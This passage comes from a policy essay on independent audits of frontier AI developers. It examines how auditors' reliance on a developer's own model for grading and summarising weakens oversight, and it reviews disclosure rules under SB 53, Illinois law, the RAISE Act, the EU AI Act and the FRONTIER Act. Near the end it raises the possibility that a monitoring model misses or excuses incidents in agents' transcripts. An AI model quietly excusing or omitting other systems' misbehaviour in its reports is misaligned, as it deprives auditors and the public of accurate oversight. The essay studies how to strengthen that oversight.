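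The levels measure how far auditors depend on the company's statements but not how far they depend on its models, an important omission when the company relies on AI analyses. At AAL-2, auditors rerun a sample of the company's tests. If a Claude model graded the original tests and also grades the reruns, matching scores show only that the model grades consistently. An AAL-4 audit, which nobody can carry out yet, would have several teams with "no shared dependencies" verify the results. That requirement would presumably stop them all from using the same model.

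The paper suggests having AI summarise material that is too sensitive for auditors to see. This could be a reasonable compromise if the auditors chose and tested the system that wrote the summaries. If the developer's own model wrote them, the auditors would be relying on an analysis they couldn't verify, just like the executives they were supposed to be checking.

### Commitments and law

Two questions show how far a law or an accord deals with this problem: whether the developer must disclose how much of an assessment AI did, and whether outside auditors may rely on the developer's AI.

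The White House accord, which six technology companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, does little about either. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and has no legal force, so an auditor could let the developer's model read all the files without breaking any law.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish how far outside evaluators took part in their assessments of catastrophic risk. It doesn't require them to publish how far AI systems took part, though one more sentence in the law could add that requirement. The state's registry of auditors addresses a different problem, identifying who does this work.

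Illinois goes further by requiring audits, though only from 2028. That gives auditors time to decide what counts as their own work. Without a rule on this, a company could meet the requirement by hiring an auditor who has the company's own model review the files.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. But a developer can report only what it has noticed, and it is less likely to notice a problem that an AI summary leaves out.

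The European Union has the strongest powers. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models. It can also evaluate the models itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may include source code. It has been able to enforce the rules with fines since August 2026. Developers of the most capable models must describe their evaluation methods in detail, which arguably includes saying where an AI did the grading. But the act doesn't specifically require them to disclose how much of the work AI did, so officials would have to ask. The Commission's experts must be independent of the company, but they might still use its model in their evaluations.

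The FRONTIER Act, a bill proposed in the US Congress, would create licensed Independent Verification Organizations to judge whether a company's safety framework keeps catastrophic risk within acceptable limits. Freedman and Hadfield, who support the bill, expect it to create a market in which verification becomes a profession and insurers can price the risk. The licensing body could also require auditors to disclose which AI models they used and how they tested those models.

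Disclosure would take little effort. For each main finding, a developer could state in its system card which AI system did the analysis, how much material it covered and how much of that material a person read. Anthropic already publishes some of these figures voluntarily.

### When auditors depend on the developer

Auditors can come to depend on a company for its cooperation as well as its money. METR doesn't take payment from developers for its assessments, and it has little need of their money because it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, but it does need their cooperation. METR's *Featured Research* acknowledges that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given METR access and free use of their models. During the Hugging Face investigation, Wijk and colleagues worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and they admit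 that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

That is an unusually honest description of how capture starts. They stand by their conclusions, and METR has published several findings that must have been unwelcome to developers. But an auditor who needs a company's invitation will always have a reason to soften criticism. A legal right of access would remove much of that pressure. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and work under standard terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor.

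Auditors are also scarce. Between March and early November, METR published at least ten reviews, tests and investigations of the leading developers. A consistent mistake by METR could affect what the public believes about several companies at once. Freedman and Hadfield argue that the talent already exists at METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, and cybersecurity and accounting firms. They are probably right about the skills, but few of those people have worked with an AI company's training records. Scarcity also encourages auditors to automate their work, for the same reasons developers did.

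Developers have good reason to keep some material secret. METR had two security incidents this year, in which attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Companies can reduce the risk of leaks by having auditors work on company premises, as OpenAI did, or on locked-down machines that let them run tests without taking data away. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have taken part in trials of one such locked-down system, but only on small models that weren't in commercial use.

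Secrecy makes it harder for auditors to use their own AI. OpenAI let the Hugging Face investigators publish only thirty excerpts of its agents' raw reasoning, so it probably would not have wanted a rival's model to read all 1,300 transcripts. An open model running on OpenAI's machines would have avoided that problem, though it might have analyzed the transcripts less well. The investigators could also have planted known incidents in the transcripts to measure how many GPT-5.6 Sol missed or excused. Both steps would have taken time, and the investigators had only six days.
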